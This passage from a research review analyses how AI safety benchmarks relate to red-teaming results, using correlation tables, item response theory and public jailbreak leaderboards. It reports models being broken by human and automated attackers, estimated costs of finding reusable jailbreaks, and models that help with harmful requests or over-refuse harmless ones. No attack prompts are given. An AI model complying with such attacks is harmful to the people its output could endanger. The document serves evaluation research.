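Two benchmarks can rank models similarly overall but differ on a particular harm, such as invasion of privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked for this with multitrait-multimethod analysis, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Researchers measure several traits by several methods and examine the correlations among all the results. If the tests measure the traits they are meant to, two methods' results for the same trait should correlate more strongly than one method's results for different traits.

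Here the traits are categories of harm and the methods are benchmarks. For privacy, the convergent correlation measures how closely different benchmarks agree when ranking the models on privacy prompts. The discriminant correlation measures how closely a single benchmark's privacy ranking matches its rankings on other categories, such as fraud. Privacy passes if the convergent correlation is higher. If it is lower, the benchmark used is a better guide to the ranking than the fact that the prompts concern privacy. All the figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rank orders and range from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

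| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
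| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the top four categories pass, and their margins are too small to be strong evidence. A single correlation of 0.84 across 13 models has a standard error of about 0.08, nearly three times the margin for fraud. It seems safer to say that, for the first six categories, the benchmarks ranked models similarly but barely distinguished one harm from another. The mix of models probably contributed, because a model with its refusals removed will do badly on fraud, malware and nearly everything else, which raises every correlation in the table.

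The last three categories fail by 0.33 to 0.40. Correlations this low are less precise, but three large gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided the scorers most and found many borderline cases. Some asked how a data breach could expose private information. One scorer might count any substantial explanation as harmful, while another required steps someone could follow. Other prompts asked how a person might feel if a company collected their travel history without consent, and scorers disagreed about whether reflecting on this was unsafe. The benchmarks' categories also match only by name, so "privacy" may cover different requests in each benchmark.

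These results limit how strongly a benchmark can be expected to correlate with a red team. If the benchmarks were interchangeable measures of privacy harm, their average correlation of 0.290 would be a rough estimate of each one's reliability. Against a red team with a reliability of 0.7, the correlation on privacy could be at most about 0.45. The same calculation for fraud gives 0.77. Red-team results could therefore seem to contradict a benchmark on privacy and support it on fraud, even if the attackers were equally good at both.

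Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one is supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal, and compared model rankings within and between groups. Rankings from safety benchmarks for the same concept were often only weakly correlated. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, produced more similar rankings than benchmarks for the same concept.

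Desai and colleagues point out that a weak correlation does not prove either benchmark wrong, since two teams may define bias differently and both measure it well. But they also found benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what they are named for. One is BBQ, a test of stereotyping that Anthropic and DeepMind used on their early assistants. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were more like their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. Companies often publish this accuracy score as the only bias result for a new model.

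### One benchmark, several kinds of refusal

Even a single benchmark can combine properties that vary separately. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether HELM Safety contains a score for one property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the benchmark's five datasets might have measured this tendency. On three of them, including the recorded attacks on Anthropic's models, average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, too high to distinguish between the models. That left HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests with an average pass rate of 67%.

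The researchers used item response theory, a method that examiners developed for analysing school and aptitude tests. A raw percentage treats every question alike. Item response theory instead estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each question. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

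The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. "Ability" here only means whatever makes a model more likely to get a safe score. The discrimination *a* determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point as ability increases. For an item with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, a model with an ability of 1 passes 73% of the time and a model with an ability of −1 passes 27% of the time. With *a* = 3, those chances are 95% and 5%, so the item separates the two models much better.

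If refusal is one property, a single θ per model should predict which requests it refuses; otherwise, the formula needs several abilities per model. Stewart and colleagues tested this on 81 models and 398 of the 400 items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted each version of the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. Log-loss measures the prediction error, so lower is better. The last column shows the typical probability that the predictions assigned to what actually happened, which is e raised to the power of minus the log-loss.

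| Assumption about models and items | Log-loss | Typical probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ability, items differ in difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, items differ only in difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, items differ in both and have a minimum chance of a pass | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, for direct requests, requests with context and copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
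| Seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's subjects | 0.255 | 77% |

The version in the first row includes the one in the second as a special case yet predicted worse, probably because it was fitted badly. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.322, the best result with one ability, and 0.258 with three. The version with three abilities predicted better in all five random splits of the data. Seven abilities did hardly better than three, so the evidence that one is too few is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

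Much of the result comes from the hundred items that ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Whether a model can reproduce lyrics depends mainly on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with whether it refuses to help with a weapon. Abilities on direct requests and on requests placed in a longer context correlated at 0.785 with each other, but at only 0.451 and 0.603 with the copyright ability. Without the copyright items, separating direct requests from those with context still improved prediction in every split, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. Stewart and colleagues do not regard this as proof of two distinct properties.

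The total score can mislead. In an invented example, model A passes 60% of the other 298 items and 90% of the copyright items, while model B passes 80% and 30%. Both score about 67% overall, but A fails twice as many of the dangerous requests. A red team that didn't test for copyright violations would probably find A much easier to attack, and someone comparing its results with HarmBench totals would conclude that the two methods disagree.

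The single score also distorted comparisons between companies. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall ability, the two companies' models still had clearly different pass rates on 13 items. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one item still showed a clear difference. Combining different kinds of items might have produced most of the apparent differences, although matching models on the same items being compared can also hide real differences. These results all depend on HELM's own scorer, which averages the scores of two language-model judges. The researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score, so partly safe answers counted as failures.

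### Factors that several benchmarks share

Item response theory can also compare whole benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), including researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks. For the 134 models with complete scores, they estimated one ability per benchmark, then used factor analysis to look for fewer underlying traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the basic equation for such an analysis, *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is a model's list of benchmark scores, *f* is its values on a few hidden factors, *L* is the weight of each factor in each benchmark, and *e* is whatever the factors don't explain.

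One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that weighed most heavily on them:

- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, a set of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal, is at the opposite end of the same factor.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse.
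- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

The average correlation between pairs of the eight benchmarks was 0.10, but some pairs were strongly correlated. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks were close to interchangeable for this set of models. Each had a correlation of roughly −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging all eight scores therefore partly cancels the strongest common signal.

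Both the number of factors and their names are tentative. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are "at least two", since their statistical criteria did not all favour three, and they say the names only summarise which benchmarks go together. The groups also match the scoring methods suspiciously closely. All four benchmarks on the refusal factor use a language model as judge. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which make up the third factor, are the only two that look for fixed phrases in the answer. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests and seems to belong with HarmBench, so part of what the study calls contextual harm could come from phrase matching. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's design could settle this if someone rescored all the answers with one judge.

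The study also found that too few prompts is not the main reason benchmarks disagree. A program chose about ten items for each model based on the model's earlier answers, and these were enough to reproduce the full HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Each benchmark thus measures something quite consistently, so adding more prompts of the same kind would do little to bring HarmBench's ranking closer to TruthfulQA's.

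### Rankings that depend on the sample

The correlation between two benchmarks is uncertain when it is calculated from only a few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests of agents. Across seven models, recognising that a recorded interaction was harmless had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing harmful tasks, suggesting a conflict between the two. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work by Perlitz and colleagues, which found that measured agreement between benchmarks changes with the number and choice of models, and with whether researchers compare whole rankings or only the top-ranked models.

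In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tried to estimate how far a model's relative safety carries over from one benchmark to another. The study tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results, producing 60,112 scored answers. The generalizability coefficient, *G*, measures the reliability of the models' average scores. It would be 1 if models kept the same relative positions on every benchmark and scaffold, and 0 if their average scores reflected no consistent differences between them.

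The estimate of *G* was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. By the reliability formula, if *G* is 0.251, a red team with a reliability of 0.7 could have a correlation of at most 0.42 with this average score. Across the confidence interval, that limit ranges from 0 to 0.78. The sample of answers was huge, but *G* depends on comparing models, and only five had complete data. The October 2026 version of the study does not support the claim that generalizability is near zero, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as evidence for it. *G* was 0.00 before Gringras removed faulty records and 0.58 without the sycophancy test.

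Changes in the models' rankings are more informative than the coefficient. Interactions between model and benchmark, where a model does relatively well on one test and badly on another, accounted for about 59% of the variance that the analysis assigned to models and their interactions. This is unsurprising because the four tests cover such different behaviour, but rankings also changed when the questions were identical. On sycophancy, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best when the questions were multiple choice, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best when models answered in their own words. The two formats also had different scorers, so this may be another case where the scorer changed the ranking.

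Another problem is that small models often produce nonsense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five sets of tests. Three of the sets came with a scorer that gives 0 for a harmful answer, 1 for a safe one and 0.5 for anything in between, including gibberish. They also compared two judges on 16 of the models. One judge, GPT-4o, scored 55% of the HarmBench answers at 0.5, but only 6% of the answers on Simple Safety Tests, a set of short and plainly unsafe requests.

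A model's average score depends on how unclear answers are counted. Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with unclear answers, scored 0.5, counted as harmful, as safe, as partly safe, or left out. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's highest and lowest rank averaged 7.4 places out of 16. On Simple Safety Tests, it averaged less than one place. The second judge, a Llama model, had the same problem, though its average gap on HarmBench was smaller (4.5 places). The judges directly contradicted each other on only 4% of HarmBench answers, and most of their disagreements were over whether an answer was unclear.

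Models trained to follow instructions produced fewer unclear answers, so a middling score may often reflect incompetence rather than partial safety. Larger models get far fewer middling scores on AirBench, one of the five tests, so the finding probably matters much less for them, though it could still affect a ranking that mixes small and large models. Red-teaming may not necessarily distinguish incompetence from safety either, because an attack fails whether the model responds with gibberish or a refusal.

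### Shared factors and unstable ranks

A few factors can explain 77% of the variation even though models move nine places when the test changes, because a high correlation across many different models still allows a good deal of reordering among similar ones. If two sets of scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the chance that they rank a random pair of models in opposite orders is arccos(ρ)/π. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, which gives a chance of 15%.

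The correlation also falls when the models are more alike. If a group's scores on one test have only a fraction *u* of the full set's spread, the expected correlation within the group is

ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²).

Starting from 0.89, and assuming that scores within each group are still roughly normal, this gives:

| Spread of the models compared | Correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
| --- | --- | --- |
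| The full set | 0.89 | 15% |
| Half the full spread | 0.70 | 25% |
| A quarter of the full spread | 0.44 | 36% |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested models with between 1 billion and about a trillion parameters. A company's choice between four leading models is closer to the case in the bottom row. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results fit this pattern, since the safest and least safe models in their set kept their places while those in the middle moved.

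Other apparent conflicts come from how the studies grouped items or benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues modelled HarmBench results with a single ability per model, but Stewart and colleagues found that one was too few. However, the version Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used had 296 usable items, about as many as remain without the copyright requests, and on those items one ability predicted nearly as well as two. Desai and colleagues found weak correlations between safety benchmarks that share a label, but the labels are broad. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have more in common than a label, since both consist of harmful requests and reward refusals. Do-Not-Answer also rewards refusals, yet it grouped with TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between agent benchmarks that test different behaviours. However, after adjusting for general knowledge, compliance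 with harmful tasks on one of those benchmarks had a correlation of 0.72 with compliance on a separate set of fixed attacks, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 0.97.

The most serious remaining disagreement is over how much of the shared variation comes from the models. The crossed experiment suggests that scorers have a large effect, and the three factors partly follow the type of scorer, but no study has yet tested every combination of prompts and scorers on a large set of models. Until one does, a comparison between a benchmark and a red team needs at least one more benchmark, with a different scorer, run on the same models. If the two benchmarks correlate at 0.4 with each other, a correlation of 0.4 with the red team is no evidence that live attackers find anything that static benchmarks miss.

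## Model rankings by benchmark and by attack

A buyer who cannot afford a red team could try to use a benchmark to identify the model that is hardest to attack, but how well this works depends on the benchmark. Tests of knowledge and reasoning seem to be poor guides, and in one small study the models that did better on them got worse safety ratings. A plain list of harmful requests was a much better guide in another experiment, although the attacker was a program and the models were small.

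### Capability benchmarks and human ratings

Most language benchmarks measure capability in areas such as school subjects, arithmetic, reading and programming. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared 160 benchmarks, mostly of this kind, with human ratings of four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which had 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators compared each model's conversations with GPT-3.5's and rated their preference from 1 to 7. At least three people judged each of the 11,291 comparisons of single exchanges and 2,081 comparisons of longer conversations. The researchers averaged the ratings by subject and correlated the averages with the benchmark scores across the four models.

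On most subjects, people preferred the models with higher benchmark scores, but their ratings for safety, adversarial harmfulness and adversarial dishonesty were negatively correlated with most of the benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to push into misbehaving. They also say that safety benchmarks may not be very good, but this hardly explains the result, since most of the 160 benchmarks do not test safety.

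Annotators chose the conversation they preferred rather than counting successful attacks, so they could have rated a large model lower either because it helped with something harmful or because it refused more stiffly than GPT-3.5 did.

The bigger problem is that there were only four models, all from one family. Scores on most capability benchmarks rise with size, so the 160 benchmarks largely rank the four models by size. The finding then amounts to a single trend, that the larger versions of Llama 2 Chat compared less well with GPT-3.5 on these subjects. Chance could produce such a trend fairly easily. With four models, the correlation between two unrelated, normally distributed scores is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, so one pair of scores in five would have a correlation stronger than 0.8 in either direction.

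Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for all the correlations, and they linked one of these to safety. But four models can never produce more than three dimensions, because a correlation uses each score's difference from the average, and any three of those differences determine the fourth.

### Plain requests and a simulated red team

The strongest evidence that a test that takes little compute can predict the results of an attack comes from *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 33 small open models on 300 harmful requests from AdvBench. Six attack programs served as the red team and together tried 727 different prompts for each request. An attack succeeded if two classifiers both flagged the same answer as harmful for at least one of those prompts. The attacks took about 29 minutes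 per request on a powerful graphics processor and made more than seven million attempts in all.

The quickest alternative was to send each request once, unaltered, which took about a second. Across model families, the share of these plain requests that a model answered had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the red team's success rate. Kendall's τ was 0.83, meaning the two tests ranked about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. Two other quick tests, which need more access to the model than a chat window gives, had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90.

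The abstract also gives a Pearson correlation of 0.87, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but this figure is not for plain requests. For those, the Pearson correlation was only 0.62 among variants of one Llama 3 model, and it was small across families. Most models answered fewer than 5% of plain requests, however easily the red team broke them, and the only exceptions were models that the red team broke almost every time. A developer could therefore use plain requests to rank these models, but not to estimate the rate of successful attacks.

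Beyer and colleagues also examined whether the low-compute tests could track the effect of a safety change. They trained one Llama 3 model to resist attacks and compared versions that had received between 1 and 300 steps of this training. Plain requests ranked the versions better than the other two low-compute tests did. Because the versions differed only in how much of the training they had received, this is the kind of evidence needed to support a surrogate endpoint, but it covers only one type of safety training and one base model.

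Several features of the experiment favour agreement. The plain test and the red team used the same 300 requests and the same two classifiers, so they could not disagree because of differences in subject matter or in the definition of harm. The models ranged from ones that developers had hardened against attack to ones with very little protection. The red team was also automated. It replayed some prompts that people had written earlier, but no person devised new attacks in response to the models' answers. The result is good evidence that a model's willingness to answer plain requests predicts how it will fare against attack software, but it remains an open question whether it also predicts the results of human red-teaming.

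Plain prompting also needs enough failures to tell models apart. With fewer than 50 requests, it ranked the models less well than the best of the other tests, because many models had a measured rate of exactly zero. A model that answers 1% of such requests has a 61% chance of refusing all of the first 50, but only a 5% chance of refusing all 300. Leading models now answer plain requests far less often than that. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in chat. Two leading models could easily tie at zero even if one were much easier to attack, so a buyer choosing between them would need thousands of requests, or harder ones.

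### Capability as a common cause

Two safety measures can also agree because both follow general capability. Ren and colleagues (2024) combined several capability benchmarks into one score and compared it with safety benchmarks across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose with capability, which would let a developer present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a problem they called "safetywashing". The bias test BBQ appears to be an example, since its accuracy score ranks models much as reasoning tests do.

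Statisticians deal with a common cause by asking how strongly two measures would correlate among models of equal capability. Let *r*(*BA*) be the correlation between a benchmark and resistance to attack, and *r*(*BC*) and *r*(*AC*) the correlations of each with capability. If the relationships are linear, the correlation with capability held constant is

[*r*(*BA*) − *r*(*BC*) × *r*(*AC*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*BC*)²)(1 − *r*(*AC*)²)].

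The adjustment can work in either direction, as two invented cases show.

| Benchmark and capability | Resistance and capability | Benchmark and resistance | Benchmark and resistance, at equal capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.59 |

The benchmark in the top row would be useless for choosing between two equally capable models, even though it appears to predict resistance to attack. The benchmark in the bottom row is a fair guide to resistance, but it appears useless because more capable models score better on it and do worse under attack.

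How much this matters depends on how closely capability and resistance are related. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attacks on leading models, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports only a weak relation. Capability benchmarks explained about a tenth of the variance in resistance between models (R² = 0.097), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, positive or negative. If capability were the only link between a benchmark and resistance, the correlation between the two would be the product of each one's correlation with capability, so it could not exceed 0.31. If the small models that Beyer and colleagues tested followed the same pattern, capability could explain only a minor part of the 0.94 correlation.

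The institute's testers eventually broke every model, so the success rate would have been 100% for all of them, but the time an attack took varied. Davies describes some models for which it rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, and attributes such gains to investment in safeguards rather than to greater intelligence. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so a ranking based on biological requests might look different from one based on everything else. Models with open weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

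Attack success depends on the attacker's capability as well as the target's. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, had language models of many sizes attack one another. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A laboratory that used the same attacking model for several years would therefore probably find its newer models harder to break, even if their safety training had not improved. In the ratings of Llama 2 Chat, by contrast, the larger models did worse. The two results do not really conflict, since one measures how often attacking models succeed and the other measures which of two conversations people prefer, but together they make it hard to generalize about whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack.

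### What the public tables count

Several organisations publish tables that compare the safety of many models. One comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), human attackers made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 anonymous models to misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as revealing secrets or using a tool for a forbidden purpose. They succeeded about 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes.

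Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. It includes tests of chemical and biological misuse, in which the company runs attacks from its public contests on each new release. It also reports live contests, the latest in November 2026.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures robustness in dollars. FAR.AI broke known attacks into components and wrote software to recombine them. It then estimated how much an attacker using this software would have to spend to find one reusable attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

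The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers 56 models and combines five tests. One adapts *FORTRESS* (2025), whose public set has 500 attack prompts written by human experts and a matching set of harmless ones. Another applies common attack methods that Artificial Analysis chose.

Arena, a company best known for ranking chatbots by users' votes, published a safety ranking of AI agents in December 2026. Arena gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, according to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026).

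| Table | What it counts | Who or what attacks | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan contest, 2025 | Successful attacks divided by chats | People | 22 |
| Gray Swan's tracker, chemical and biological misuse | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attacks collected from earlier contests | 54 |
| Gray Swan's contest, November 2026 | Successful attacks divided by messages sent | People | 24 |
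| FAR.AI's leaderboard, July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a reusable attack | Software | 4 |
| Artificial Analysis' Safety Index, December 2026 | Harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals | Fixed prompts and common attack methods | 56 |
| Arena's agent table, December 2026 | Runs in which the agent helps | Nobody (fixed requests from real chats) | 15 |

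No model appears in all of these tables, because the 2025 contest and FAR.AI's leaderboard have no models in common. The four models that FAR.AI tested came out after the contest ended.

Gray Swan's 2025 attack success rate divides successes by chats, not by goals. If successes were counted by goal, the models would have tied, since participants broke every model many times on all 44 behaviours. The five leading participants each finished with exactly 924 different successes, which is 44 × 21, so they had perhaps broken everything on offer. The rate per chat still separates the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the version that reasons before answering, had the lowest rate at 1.47%, or one success in about 68 chats, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest at 6.49%, or one in about 15. The table is therefore closer to a measure of effort, like FAR.AI's dollars or the institute's hours, than of whether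 a model can be broken.

More capable models did not reliably do better in the contest. Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 2.44%, was about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5, at 2.58%. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a rate of 5.89%, while Cohere's far smaller Command R had 3.72%. OpenAI's o3-mini had a slightly higher rate when given more time to reason (4.75% against 4.23%), whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly lower rate with reasoning. Gaps this small could easily depend on who attacked which model.

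The November 2026 contest produced a wider range of rates, from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates do not show how much models have improved since 2025, because Gray Swan now calculates them per message rather than per chat, and a chat can contain many messages. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model, so a contest with different entrants might well have produced different rates.

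FAR.AI found a much larger spread between models than either contest did. It needed an estimated $58 to find an attack that worked against xAI's Grok 4.5 in every field it tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried. FAR.AI estimates that breaking them in this way would cost more than $14,000, but this is a lower limit for both, so the two models are tied. The estimates assume an unskilled attacker. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of reusable attacks by about ten.

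The result for Grok 4.5 looks very different from its developer's own tests of neighbouring versions. For Grok 4.20, xAI reported violation rates of 0.00 to 0.02 in chat, even when the requests came with an attack. For Grok 4.6, xAI reported the best result of any model on an outside benchmark that tests whether models refuse disguised biological hazards while still completing routine work. The three versions may simply differ. But a single model could produce results like these, because a benchmark averages over its attacks while FAR.AI searched for the best one. Suppose that an evaluator tries 1,000 attacks on the same requests, and 999 of them never work while one works on 80% of the requests. The average success rate is 0.08%, which a developer would round to zero, yet anyone who finds the one good attack can use it again and again. A low average is a good sign for users who meet attacks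 at random, and much weaker evidence about an attacker who can search. (Grok 4.20 did far worse as an agent, with a violation rate of 0.30 on a test of harmful tasks, so even its fixed tests gave no single verdict.)

Artificial Analysis' index won't necessarily match a ranking based only on attacks. Models score higher on it for answering harmless requests, and models that do this well tend to refuse fewer harmful ones. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open models locally without a separate safety filter. It chose these conditions to reflect what a motivated attacker could do, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. A gap between an open and a closed model may therefore come from a filter rather than the model itself.

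Arena's table involves no attacks, but the number of tries matters a lot even for plain requests. On average, the models helped in about 15% of runs, and they helped at least once in five runs on 28.8% of requests. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate, helping in 3.6% of runs, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%. M3.1 Flash helped at least once in five runs on 68.3% of requests. That share would have been about 95% if the model had been equally likely to help with every request, so its failures were concentrated on some of them. How an answer is scored also matters more for agents than for chatbots. According to 凤凰网, in 29.5% of cases a model used a tool before refusing.

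The tables share so few models that the best available comparison is between companies, and it is only descriptive. Anthropic's models took the first three places in the 2025 contest, and both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks. On the tracker's chemical and biological tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, also from OpenAI, had rates of 1.4% and 2.9%, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. This matches the order of the two companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Grok 2 came fifteenth of 22 in the contest, and Grok 4.5 was the weakest model on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

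A company's ranking therefore seems to hold to some extent whether its models face human attackers, recorded attacks or software, perhaps because a company that invests in safeguards does so for all its models. The company's ranking is still a rough guide to how any particular model will do. In the 2025 contest, OpenAI's models ranged from 2.41% to 4.75%, and Grok 2, at 4.15%, did better than two of them.

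### Which models, and how many

The correlation between two of these tables could take almost any value, depending on which models are included. The number of models is the simplest part of the problem. If two tests are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, the chance of a correlation stronger than 0.8 in either direction depends on the number of models as follows.

| Models compared | Chance of a correlation beyond ±0.8 |
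| --- | --- |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 7 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.5% |

These figures assume that the models are independent, but variants of one base model tend to share its weaknesses. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.94 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.88 to 0.97 if it comes from 33 independent models, and about 0.54 to 0.99 if it comes from six. Beyer and colleagues tested many variants of a few base models, from six families, so the real uncertainty probably lies between the two.

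Mixing very different models inflates a correlation. Suppose that half of the models have had safety training and half have not, and that within each half the benchmark and the red team are completely unrelated. If the averages of the two halves are *D* standard deviations apart on both tests, the correlation across all the models is

(*D*²/4) / (1 + *D*²/4).

The correlation is 0.5 with a gap of two standard deviations and 0.8 with a gap of four. So a study could report a correlation of 0.8 for a benchmark that only detects whether a model has had safety training, which a buyer would usually already know.

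The same arithmetic can hide real agreement. Suppose instead that the models come from two companies and the two tests have a correlation of 0.8 within each company. One company's models refuse plain requests more often but give way more easily to persistent attackers, so the companies' averages differ by two standard deviations on each test, in opposite directions. The correlation across all the models is then (0.8 − 1)/(1 + 1), or −0.1. A reader who saw only this figure would conclude that the benchmark was worthless, although it ranks each company's own models quite well. Restricting a comparison to similar models also lowers the correlation, as it does between two benchmarks.

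Agreement between rankings of only a few models establishes little, because it can easily arise by chance. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks four models, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied as the safest. A random ranking of the four would put the same two on top one time in six.

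## Recorded attacks and live attackers

Some public tables report how models respond to attacks that people devised earlier against other models, which makes them part red-teaming and part benchmark. Models keep changing after the attacks are recorded, so a high pass rate becomes harder to interpret every year.

### The 2022 attacks as a benchmark

HELM Safety replays attacks that crowdworkers made on Anthropic's models in 2022. It evidently uses a sample, because the original collection had 38,961 attacks, while AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, an entry in a Stanford catalogue of test results, lists 995 items and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) counts 1,000. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety, they found full published results on these attacks for only three of their 24 models, all three made by Anthropic, and ran the test on the others themselves.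 The AIMS entry now covers 81 models and marks the test as saturated.

On this set and two others in HELM Safety, Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Item response theory gives a way to calculate how much information a test loses at that level. An item with discrimination *a* that a model passes with probability *P* adds

*a*² × *P*(1 − *P*)

to the information about the model's ability. *P*(1 − *P*) peaks at 0.25, when the model passes half the time, and is only 0.065 at a pass rate of 93%. The 995 items therefore tell an evaluator at most as much about a typical model as 260 equally discriminating items of medium difficulty would. The true figure is probably lower, because models almost always pass some items and fail mostly on a few.

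If two models each pass about 93% of the items, their pass rates would need to differ by roughly two percentage points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. The test can still detect when a model has become much worse, such as when it passes only 85%.

Some of the remaining failures may not be harmful answers. If the judge caught 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, a measured failure rate of 7% would correspond to a true rate of about 2.4%. Stewart and colleagues also counted partial scores as failures. According to Shaik and colleagues, the meaning of a 0.5 score in HELM depends on the benchmark. On HarmBench it marks an answer that neither complies nor openly refuses, and on Simple Safety Tests it marks one that is potentially but not decisively unsafe.

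### Why old attacks stop working

The pass rate is probably high partly because most of the attacks never worked. The crowdworkers who wrote them rated only about 35% as successful. If HELM's sample is random, about two-thirds of its items had already failed against the models they were written for. That would leave a rise from roughly 65% to 93% to explain, though the first figure comes from the attackers' ratings and the second from an automated judge.

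A set that keeps only successful attacks has a different problem. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some recorded successes were lucky. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and *p* differs between attacks, then the attacks that succeeded once will succeed on a second run with average probability

E[*p*²] / E[*p*],

where E means the average over all the attacks tried. Suppose that half of the attacks work 10% of the time and half work 50% of the time. On the first run 30% succeed, and when an evaluator replays those on the same model, only 43% succeed again. Someone who replayed them on a newer model could easily mistake this fall for progress.

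Apart from these sampling effects, the pass rate may rise for three main reasons. Developers may have trained on the attacks, the attacks may have exploited weaknesses specific to the older models, or newer models may really be safer.

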